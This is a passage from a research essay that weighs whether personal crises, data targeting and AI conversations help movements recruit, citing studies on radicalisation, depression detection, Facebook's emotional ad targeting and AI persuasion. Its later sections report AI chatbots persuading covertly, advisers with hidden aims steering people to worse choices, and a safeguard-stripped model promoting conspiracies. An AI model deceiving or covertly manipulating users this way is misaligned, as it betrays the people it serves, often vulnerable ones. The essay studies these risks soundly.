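| Recent job loss | no estimate | 0.37 |

Most private troubles have little or no connection with radical attitudes. The estimate for life events, based on nearly 19,000 people, can't be distinguished from zero, although the category is broad and may mix good changes with bad ones. Personal strain has a stronger link, but that estimate rests on three samples totaling about 1,700 people, and its correlation of 0.13 means that strain accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's attitudes. Grievances about discrimination and unfairness are linked to attitudes about as strongly as strain is, while a way of thinking that excuses wrongdoing is linked much more strongly.

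Job loss is the exception, correlating more strongly with radical behaviour than having extremist or delinquent peers does. But this result comes from only two estimates, which differed considerably, and many of the studies of behaviour compared violent radicals with non-violent ones. If job loss separates those two groups, it may help explain why existing extremists turn violent more than why people become extremists. Relationship problems had no reliable connection with radical behaviour.

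The correlations for peers and attitudes probably overstate their effects. Extremists choose extremist friends, so some of the correlation with peers probably reflects the effect of belief on friendship. Excusing violence is also close to supporting it, so a correlation between the two is expected. Nearly all the samples were measured at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. Adopting an ideology doesn't cause a bereavement, so the correlation with bereavement may be small but closer to a true effect.

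*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries about their willingness to use violence for their religion or for the governing party they supported. It tested the twelve strongest known correlates of that willingness together to see which still mattered after accounting for the others. The three that stood out were finding justifications for violence, an obsessive passion for the cause, and feeling discriminated against. In a further sample of 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, the first two held up well, but the link with discrimination was weaker and uncertain.

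None of the twelve factors was a life event. Bélanger and colleagues chose them from the top of the list that Wolfowicz and colleagues had compiled, and life events ranked far lower. Their study therefore doesn't test the effect of a personal crisis, but it does suggest that a man who feels that others look down on his group, and who already partly believes that violence is justified, is a more likely recruit for an extremist movement than one who has just been divorced.

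Case histories give a very different impression. *Radicalisation in adolescents* reports an analysis by Cherney and colleagues of 33 radicalised young Australians. In 88% of cases, a significant event seemed to start or speed up radicalisation. These events included break-ups, deaths in the family, humiliating police searches and cancelled passports. Again there was no comparison group, and many teenagers go through a break-up. Governments also tend to cancel the passports of people they already suspect, so radicalisation had probably begun before those cancellations.

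Crisis may still matter in combination with other factors. *Risk of What and Why?*, a study of people considered susceptible to violent extremism, found no direct link between poor mental health and extremist action. Depression and self-harm were linked to childhood trauma and to being easy to exploit, and being easy to exploit was linked to belonging to an extreme group. A population-wide average can miss an indirect link like this if it affects only a few people.

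### Grief, illness, money trouble and loneliness

These troubles do seem to differ, though no study has compared all four in the same people.

Illness has the clearest link with religion, because McFarland and colleagues measured people before they fell ill. They found a small link between illness and seeking comfort in religion.

There is little good evidence on whether grief makes people more likely to join, even though many churches advertise to the bereaved. Smith's survey groups deaths with illness and accidents. Albrecht and Cornwall found that a death tended to make religion less important to people. On extremism, *Youth mental health and religiously framed radicalization* lists an Israeli study that treats radicalisation as a way of making sense of a traumatic bereavement. This explanation is plausible in some cases but may not apply to a death from old age.

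Money trouble is related differently to religious change and to extremism. In the pandemic survey, financial worry was associated with both gaining and losing devotion, and in Smith's survey people on low incomes were no more likely than others to have had a religious change. Unemployment is barely related to radical attitudes but more closely related to radical behaviour. Perhaps a job restrains people from acting on radical views, because it gives them something to lose and takes up their time, but does little to change those views.

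Loneliness, which pastors and marketers often mention, made no detectable difference to devotion in the pandemic survey. People whose devotion rose, fell or stayed the same had almost identical loneliness scores. But they already had a religion, and churches were largely closed to anyone looking for company. In research on extremism, having few social contacts correlates weakly with radical attitudes. Exclusion may matter more. *The abortion divide* cites research in which exclusion made people feel insignificant, which led them to identify more with extreme groups.

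### A modest increase from a low base

The Christchurch figures, probably the best guide to the size of the effect, at least for religion, suggest that a severe shock makes people about one and a half times as likely to say they have taken up a faith. The link between personal strain and radical attitudes is of similar size, with a correlation of 0.13 that corresponds very roughly to odds 1.6 times as high. For life events in general, the same conversion gives odds less than a tenth higher.

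An increase of this size adds few members to a movement that few people join. The invented movement that gained four members from its general advertisement would gain six if it could show the ad only to people in crisis. Political violence is even rarer than joining. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that under 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them. If losing a job multiplied someone's risk of committing political violence by five, a risk of one in a million would rise to only five in a million.

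A modest effect can also look large from inside a movement. Suppose 30% of the population has recently been through a crisis, and that a recent crisis makes people one and a half times as likely to join. Then 39% of recruits will have been through one, and even more may say they have when they look back. A pastor who hears these stories every week could reasonably believe that crisis is what brings people to church.

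These studies could understate how well approaching people in crisis works, because they measured how people changed in the ordinary course of life, whether or not anyone had invited them to anything. If Lofland and Stark were right that a crisis leads people to join only when they also have a bond with a member, the effect in Christchurch is an average over many people who never met a keen believer and a few who did, and it could be much larger for those few. Testing this would mean sending the same invitation to people in crisis and to similar people who are not in crisis, then counting how many in each group were still attending a year later. The studies also left two years or more between questionnaires, so they can't show whether an invitation works better in the week after a funeral than six months later.

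The calculation for the invented movement also assumes that the movement knows exactly who is in crisis. If software has to infer this from people's data, some of the people it selects will not be in crisis, and the gain will be even smaller.

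## Whether machines can find people in crisis

A movement that wants to find people in crisis can use consumer records, search terms, social media behaviour and chatbot conversations.

### Who holds the data

Data brokers compile consumer records and sell them to companies such as Gloo. Wunderman Thompson, Gloo's supplier until 2021, told reporters that its sources included licensed partners and voluntary surveys, according to Fox Business. The Christian Post's *More than 30K churches using big data from tech firm Gloo* reproduces an example from Gloo's marketing, in which data show that a person is spiritual and has "a high propensity for depression". In the example, the person might then join a small group at church, see a therapist and work with a personal trainer.

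Google records what people search for, but a church that advertises beside search results about grief learns who a searcher is only if that person clicks the ad and leaves their details. The church can't tell how many of the other searchers were grieving and how many were worried about a friend or writing an essay.

Social media companies hold posts, photos and records of who talks to whom, but they mostly keep this data and sell advertisers access to an audience. Whoever runs a chatbot holds its conversations, so a ministry can read what enquirers tell its own chatbot but not what they tell ChatGPT. Researchers have measured how well software detects distress in posts and chats. For consumer records, official statistics can at least put an upper limit on how accurate Gloo's best-known prediction could have been.

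### The divorce model

Gloo's model started from 30,000 divorced couples and matched more than 33 million married Americans to their pattern. In 2021, the year reporters described the model, 1,831,717 people in the United States got divorced, according to *Divorces in the Last Year and Divorce Rates* (Westrick-Payne, 2025), which uses the Census Bureau's annual survey. Even if the model had identified every one of them, only 5.6% of the 33 million would have divorced within the year, and the other 31 million would have been flagged without divorcing in that time.

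That 5.6% is the model's maximum possible precision, the share of people it flags who have the problem. CDC's *Marriage and Divorce* gives a lower count of 672,502 divorces in 2023, or about 1.35 million people, which would reduce the maximum to 4.1%, but that count leaves out five states.

A real model would also miss some divorces. In Westrick-Payne's figures, 13.4 of every 1,000 married people divorced in 2021. That implies about 137 million married people, of whom Gloo had matched roughly a quarter. Picking 33 million married people at random would give a precision of about 1.3%, and the model could at best be about four times as precise.

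In a report for Westside Family Church, Gloo predicted that 25% of nearby marriages might be on the verge of divorce. The model matched a similar share of married people nationally, so Gloo may simply have counted the local people who fitted the pattern. Either way, "on the verge" must mean something much looser than a divorce within a year.

Gloo could fairly answer that a marriage can be miserable for years without ending, and that a church wants to help those couples too. Counting divorces over four years raises the share of matches that could have been right, but only to 23% at most, since about 7.4 million people divorced between 2021 and 2024. But Gloo built the model from couples who had divorced, and the traits they shared included high credit-card activity and recent travel bookings, which many happy couples also have. If some of the records dated from after the couples separated,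 the travel could even have been a result of the divorce.

The ceiling on how often the model could be right is low mainly because it flagged so many people. If Gloo had kept only the 100,000 with the highest scores, it might have been right much more often, but it would have missed at least 94% of the year's divorces. Every model of this kind involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

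The harm from wrongly flagging people as divorcing depends on how the flags are used. A few million mistaken matches across the country do little harm if a church is deciding whether to run a marriage course. But if it wants to contact people individually, most of those it approaches about divorce won't be getting divorced.

### Depression in posts and chats

Most research on detecting distress is about depression, partly because a short questionnaire gives researchers a score to check the software against. A score of 10 or more means at least moderate symptoms, though it is not a diagnosis. Researchers often report the software's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the software ranks a random person with symptoms above a random person without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

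The table combines results from two 2026 studies, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* by Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, and *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* by Tieleman, Bell and colleagues. The second study also lists earlier work. The Instagram result is for more severe symptoms than the others.

| Text | People in the study | AUC |
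|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT histories | 766 | 0.59 |
| Instagram posts | 749 | 0.63 |
| Clinical notes by prescribers | 48,594 | 0.81 |
| Chats with a mental health chatbot | 3,953 | 0.88 |

The 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, and 195 of them had at least moderate symptoms. The best model flagged about 280 people, of whom about 95 had such symptoms and about 185 did not. It missed the other 100 people with these symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with 25% if people were picked at random. Sehgal and colleagues consider this far too weak for screening.

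The model only counted kinds of words, such as "I" and "me" or expressions of anxiety. A large language model that reads the conversations might well do better. The people with symptoms had an average of 238 conversations, of which about 6% concerned mental health, or about 14 per person.

Tieleman and colleagues had much more revealing text. They work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. They trained a language model to estimate a user's questionnaire score from the first week of chats, then tested it on 422 other users. When the model flagged someone as having at least moderate symptoms, it was right 91% of the time.

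But about 80% of those users had such symptoms, so flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. Suppose a church ran the same model on 1,000 people of whom only 100 had symptoms. At the error rates measured on Ash's users, it would flag 92 of the 100, but also 324 of the other 900, so the share of flagged people who had symptoms would fall to 22%. The true share may be even lower, because the model gave only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms a score in the minimal range. Tieleman and colleagues attribute this to training the model on people who were mostly doing badly.

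A weak detector adds very little to recruitment. Suppose again that 30% of the population has recently been through a crisis and that a crisis makes people one and a half times as likely to join. A detector that improved on chance by as much as the ChatGPT model did would raise the share of the audience in crisis from 30% to 40%. A movement that gained four members from a general advertisement would gain about 4.2 from one targeted with the detector.

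### When a model meets new people

Detectors tend to do much worse on people who differ from those in the training data. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four models, older and smaller than those behind today's chatbots, on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depressed, anxious or stressed. Their AUC was about 0.98 on further posts from the same collection, but between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter. On Twitter, the models' confidence also differed from their accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, which made it nearly meaningless.

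The words that most influenced the models also differed between platforms. In 14 of 16 comparisons, two platforms' top-ten lists had no words in common.

Some of the fall comes from the design of the test. Pall and Yadav converted the emotion labels on the Reddit and Twitter posts into conditions, counting anger as stress and fear as anxiety. A model that classified an angry tweet as normal would be marked wrong, even though that answer may have been sensible. The posts were also much shorter than the training texts.

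Retraining each model on a few hundred labelled posts from the new platform raised its AUC by about 0.22 on average. A platform can collect such labels, for example by surveying its users, but a church that buys a finished model usually can't and may not find out that the model needs retraining.

Large language models have made it easier to build a detector because they can do the job without special training. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), such models labelled depressive emotions in Reddit posts about as well as models trained for the task. However, they can perform worse on new material. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) describes a test of several language models, including GPT-5, on a standard set of interviews about mental health. All of them did substantially worse on an extended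 version of the set, where their scores ranged from about 23 to 66 out of 100.

Good results on such interviews may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Tieleman and colleagues cite research that found many models trained on the original set got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions rather than from people's answers.

A detector can also work for one group and fail for another on the same platform. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2024 study whose model, trained on Facebook posts by White users, produced estimates that correlated at 0.39 with White users' depression scores but at only 0.13 with Black users' scores. The researchers suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language. *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) replied that Facebook is a public place, and that people who face prejudice have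 good reason to share their distress in more private settings instead. If this is right, a chatbot might pick up distress that never appears in someone's posts.

### Deaths, break-ups and lost jobs

A church that runs a grief group needs to know who has lost someone, which a depression score doesn't show. People sometimes disclose such events online. *Analyzing the Engagement of Social Relationships During Life Event Shocks* (2023) studied Twitter users who had disclosed a break-up, a crime, the death of someone close or an unexpected job loss. The researchers had to filter out tweets about other people's misfortunes, and their method could not find people who didn't post about their own.

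Language models can sort such announcements fairly well. In *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs*, Liakata, Hills and colleagues (2025) had people label the life events in 350 Reddit posts, using categories such as "relationship and loss" and "career and education". The best combination of models scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no missed labels and no wrong ones. The researchers' ethical approval ruled out commercial models, so they used medium-sized open ones, and the best current models may do better. But the posts came from a mental health dataset. Most posts in an ordinary feed don't mention such events, which gives a model many more chances to raise a false alarm.

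Liakata and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how well each writer was coping, on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling the model which life events the post contained reduced its average squared error from 4.15 to 3.80. Telling it the writer's symptoms helped about twice as much, reducing the error from 4.17 to 3.38. The researchers attribute this to the same event affecting people very differently. So even a perfect list of recent deaths and divorces would be only a rough guide to who was in crisis.

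Loneliness is harder to detect because lonely people often have no particular event to post about. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found that no category of words correlated with loneliness more strongly than about 0.12. Of the 31 categories reliably linked to loneliness, 27 were also reliably linked to depression. Software that looks for lonely people by their choice of words will therefore find many depressed people, who may not be lonely.

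### Facebook's document on insecure teenagers

Facebook has much more data on people than the words in their posts. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian described a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, it concerned users as young as 14. Algorithms could analyse what they posted and whom they interacted with to work out when they felt "defeated", "useless" or a "failure". The document described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". It also set out a weekly pattern, in which young people built confidence from Monday to Thursday and showed off their achievements at the weekend.

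In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading and wrote that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". The company said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis with anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that it had never used the analysis to target advertisements. Facebook admitted that the work had skipped its usual research review.

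Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and later wrote a book about it, gave a very different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*, she testified that the company could identify when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. In her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she called the practice widespread and said the company drew on deleted posts, private conversations and data from brokers as well as what people chose to publish.

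Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then released some of the company's internal messages from the time of the leak. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Grassley (2025) described an exchange in which Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president for policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another thread, an employee wrote that there was "some level" of behavioural targeting.

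These messages are hard to reconcile with the confident public denial. They don't show that any advertiser paid to reach teenagers who felt like failures, only that the possibility couldn't be ruled out. Wynn-Williams's testimony is more direct, though she is in a legal dispute with the company, which she sued in June 2026.

Meta, as the company is now called, has repeatedly cited its 2017 statement. Senators wrote in September 2025 that the company had not questioned the accuracy of the messages, according to Capitol Releases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) shows that Grassley was still asking for a full answer in July 2026. This does not establish how often the algorithms were right about a teenager's mood. The research on posts suggests they would often have been wrong, but those researchers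 could not see deleted photos or private messages.

### How advertisements can concentrate on vulnerable people

Sherman's answer may have an innocent explanation, but not a more reassuring one. Even if a company offers no tool for targeting by emotion, its software can still send advertisements to people in a particular emotional state.

As an invented example, suppose a church pays to show an advertisement about grief to anyone in a city and asks the platform to get as many clicks as it can. Recently bereaved people make up 2% of residents. They click 4% of the times they see the advertisement, and everyone else clicks 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that once the delivery software learns from the first clicks, it gives the bereaved five times their original share of views.

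| | Shown evenly | After the software adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Bereaved people who see it | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Other people who see it | 98,000 | 90,000 |
| Clicks from bereaved people | 80 | 400 |
| Clicks from other people | 490 | 450 |

The church gets 850 clicks instead of 570, and the share from bereaved people rises from 14% to 47%. The software can do this without a category for grief, because it can use anything that correlates with clicking, such as a recent visit to a funeral director's page.

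Accuracy matters much less in recruitment than in medical screening. Nine in ten of the people who saw the adjusted advertisement were not bereaved. That would be a very poor result for a diagnostic test, but for the church each mistake meant only one wasted view.

Researchers have audited how platforms deliver advertisements by buying some themselves. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook with identical audience settings. Without being asked to, Facebook showed advertisements for lumber jobs mostly to men and those for supermarket cashiers mostly to women, and its delivery also differed by race.

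In a 2023 study more relevant to vulnerability, some of the same researchers recorded the advertisements that 132 Facebook users saw over three months. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see scams, clickbait and other advertisements that participants found objectionable. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of these advertisements, so the researchers inferred that Facebook's own delivery software was partly responsible.

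Those audits concerned sex, race and age, which researchers can look up or ask about once. Grief is harder to study because it changes over time. An audit of grief would need a large panel of people willing to report a death soon after it happened and share the advertisements they saw before and after. Until someone runs such an audit, nobody can say how strongly delivery software concentrates advertisements about grief on grieving people.

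## How much targeted messages and AI conversations change beliefs

The best evidence on whether preaching can change people's beliefs comes from a trial in the Philippines that used neither AI nor personal data. The trial, reported in *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2018), studied a course that International Care Ministries, an evangelical charity, runs for very poor families.

Pastors picked 320 communities where they did not yet minister and listed the poorest households in each. The researchers then randomly assigned each community to receive religious lessons, lessons in health and small business, both, or nothing. The course met once a week for 15 weeks, and religion took up half an hour of each full session. A local pastor taught that part, and six volunteers from the pastor's church offered support and encouragement. Much of the teaching was about hardship. Participants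 learned, for example, that believers "will discover joy in sorrow, strength in weakness".

Six months after the course, the researchers compared answers from 6,276 households. People invited to the religious lessons scored 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on three scales of religiosity. A gain that size would move someone from the middle of the group past another 3 to 5% of its members. They also attended about one more service a year, from a base of about 40, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

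At 30 months the invited group was no longer more religious than the others, but its members were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic and 2.3 points more likely to call themselves Protestant. This is probably the closest any experiment has come to measuring conversion.

Only about 2% of people in these communities initially described themselves as "not religious at all", so the trial shows how far a course can strengthen or redirect a faith but provides little evidence on whether it can create one. The pastors had also checked beforehand which households were willing to take part.

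The trial can't fully separate the effect of the religious teaching from the effect of regular company either. The religious lessons made a clear difference in communities that would otherwise have had nothing, but no reliable difference where families were already meeting every week with church volunteers to learn about health and business. Sceptics who think people join through friends might expect this, although the gap between the two comparisons was small enough to be chance.

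The results give mixed support to the view that outreach helps people. Household income was 9.2% higher at six months, but life satisfaction had not changed and participants felt slightly poorer compared with their neighbours. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Christian Values Program on Poverty Alleviation* reports that the income gain had disappeared by 30 months, although people who had received only the religious lessons now felt better off than the comparison group.

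### Messages matched to the person

The Philippine course gave everyone the same lessons. Sellers of personalisation say that a message works better when it suits the person who receives it, and for years their favourite evidence was a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and her colleagues of Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Some advertisements, for instance, were written for extraverts and others for introverts, and Matz's team guessed which people were which from the pages they had liked. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than those that did not.

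Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that the comparison was not a true experiment. Matz's team chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery software then picked which people in them saw each advertisement. The people who saw a matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to personality. The objection is serious because the same software later showed advertisements for lumber jobs mostly to men without being set to do so. It is therefore unclear how much of the 40% came from the matching.

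Language models removed the problem because researchers could write a message for each participant and decide at random who got it. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to people's demographic and political details. Among 8,587 participants, the tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Matz and her colleagues got a result more favourable to tailoring the same year. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, they had ChatGPT match messages to traits such as personality and moral outlook, and the messages shifted attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Stating an intention is easier than acting on it, so this result is limited evidence that such messages change what people buy or how they vote.

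The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation is weaker than first reported. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with these facts was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent, raising the odds of greater agreement by 81%. GPT-4 without them was not reliably better than a human. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, which is the comparison that tests personalisation, but *Author Correction* (2026) acknowledged that this finding came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but the plausible range runs from a slight decrease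 to more than a doubling.

In the largest test, with 76,977 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a very small benefit from using personal information. The benefit was similar for all three methods they tried, including one in which the model read the participant's own explanation of their view before arguing.

Personalising a message can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. In both, appeals written to suit someone other than the recipient did worse than general ones. Appeals written to suit the recipient raised more than general ones only in the second study.

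This is a problem for anyone who personalises messages based on a guess. Suppose a general message gets replies from 1% of people, while a message about depression gets replies from 2% of people who are depressed and 0.5% of people who aren't. If a movement sent the second message to people flagged by the model that read ChatGPT histories, of whom 34% had symptoms, 1.01% would reply, so detecting and tailoring would have gained it almost nothing.

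None of these studies was designed to test personalisation based on a recent crisis. The closest information used was employment status, one of the six personal facts in the debate experiment.

### What makes AI persuasive in conversation

Conversation has a much larger effect than personalisation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Voters' choice of presidential candidate is usually harder to influence than their opinions on policy, but PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments in which a chat of about six minutes moved American voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

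In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could study what the AI would have written in their place. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

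| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This is consistent with the 2025 experiments, in which telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and some psychological techniques made it less persuasive.

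Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their conversation partner was making things up. A movement with false doctrines would therefore be at no obvious disadvantage, at least within a single conversation.

It's less clear how useful 37 checkable claims would be to a recruiter. Such claims suit a policy argument, such as one about rent control. A widow who wonders whether God has abandoned her doesn't lack statistics, and nobody has tested whether an AI that presents many facts would persuade her at all. This kind of persuasion is more useful to a political or extremist movement, because much of its case consists of claims about what is happening in the country.

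### Into and out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than policy opinions, which are often weakly held, and they are closer to what extremist groups teach. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4, which answered the specific reasons they gave for believing it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

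*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of the same model was about as persuasive. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the AI's arguments more highly and found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

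When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points but did not weaken its ability to reduce belief. Some of the remaining rise came from true facts presented misleadingly, which a fact-checker would struggle to object to.

The researchers ended each misleading conversation by having an AI correct the false claims, and belief then dropped below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from a source the person had just been talking to, and an extremist recruiter wouldn't provide one. The researchers had to correct the claims for ethical reasons, so the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted.

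In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Conversations arguing against the theory cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while conversations arguing for it raised that share by at most about nine points, depending on the model, and the increases could have been due to chance. People whose private belief had grown were apparently reluctant to express it publicly. Joining a movement is usually public too, so a recruiter would have to overcome the same reluctance.

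Costello and colleagues also examined whose beliefs changed most. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while those who used it often changed theirs less. Religiosity, politics and age made no reliable difference. The characteristics they reported did not include being in a personal crisis.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments end by asking participants for a rating on a screen. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who had talked with a persuasive AI, for an average of seven minutes, were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave slightly more money from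 a bonus, about 8p extra.

To sign the petition, people had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. A marketer like Jason Ake would have counted every signature as a marketing conversion. Signing is the closest match in the research to what churches ask of people who click on a grief advertisement.

But the AI's effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on whether they acted. The versions that shifted opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and filling a conversation with information helped only to change opinions. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. In recruitment, AI may be good at getting sympathisers to take a first step, which is different from winning over someone who had no interest. The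 people at City on a Hill were such sympathisers, since their pastor described them as already moving towards the church.

The donations to Save the Children were also small, and participants gave them from a £1 bonus rather than money they already had. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7p.

### How quickly the effects fade

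A movement needs people to stay persuaded. Several of the experiments followed up with their participants, and the table shows the results. The experiments used different measures, so the table is better for comparing before with after within each experiment than for comparing one experiment with another.

| Experiment | First measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Political chat with GPT-4o (2025) | Taken as 100% | 36% to 42% left after one month |
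| AI on UK policies (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |
| AI appeal for Save the Children | 21p of a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new gift after about 4.5 months |
| Philippine religious lessons | 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations at six months | No difference in religiosity at 30 months |

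A change of about two points that lasts most of a year after a single 14-minute conversation is still remarkable, and hard to explain as people merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The donation result is more discouraging for a recruiter, because people who were talked into giving in the spring were no more generous than anyone else in September.

The fading may matter less if contact continues. A church that gets a phone number can call within the week, while much of the effect remains, and a member can then gradually befriend the person. A chatbot could also talk to the person again. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or build on it.

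### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through the persuasion. Outside an experiment, people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that any comparison between chatbots and ordinary campaigning has to account for both steps.

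Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested targeted messages and AI conversations together. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built to resemble ChatGPT. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly split the users into three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third also had a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

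The researchers estimated how much each treatment would have shifted a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted it by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a very small shift. The single open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points.

The covert campaign never reached many of the users. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday conversations about money and work, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of users had encountered it, so the team added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. By the end, 40% of users still had not encountered it, even though they were paid to have ten conversations a week.

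Low exposure explains only part of the result, because people who received the covert arguments were persuaded far less than those in the open conversation. The covert passages were short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to make covert arguments were no more persuaded than the rest, which suggests that the effects of brief arguments may not add up.

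Timing somewhat exaggerates the gap between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many covert mentions had happened days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times the average, though still less than a third of the open effect. If the open conversation's 21-point effect faded at the rate seen in the debater experiments, about three points would be left within a year.

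Users of the chatbot modified to persuade covertly were somewhat more likely to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though the instruction was deliberately mild.

A church or party can't rewrite ChatGPT's instructions, but it can run its own chatbot and hide its purpose. The eight-week experiment may understate the risk from such a chatbot, because people used Velez's chatbot for whatever they liked and it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Someone who opens a chatbot for grief support will probably talk about grief every time, which would give the sponsor a chance to promote its cause in almost every conversation.

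Covert persuasion seems to be weak when an AI has to wait for the subject to come up and much stronger when people have come for advice on that subject. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave AI advisers a hidden aim while people consulted them about a decision. The odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Choosing an option in an experiment is a far smaller decision than choosing a religion, but it may not be much smaller than deciding to attend a first meeting.

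### From a persuasive chat to a new member

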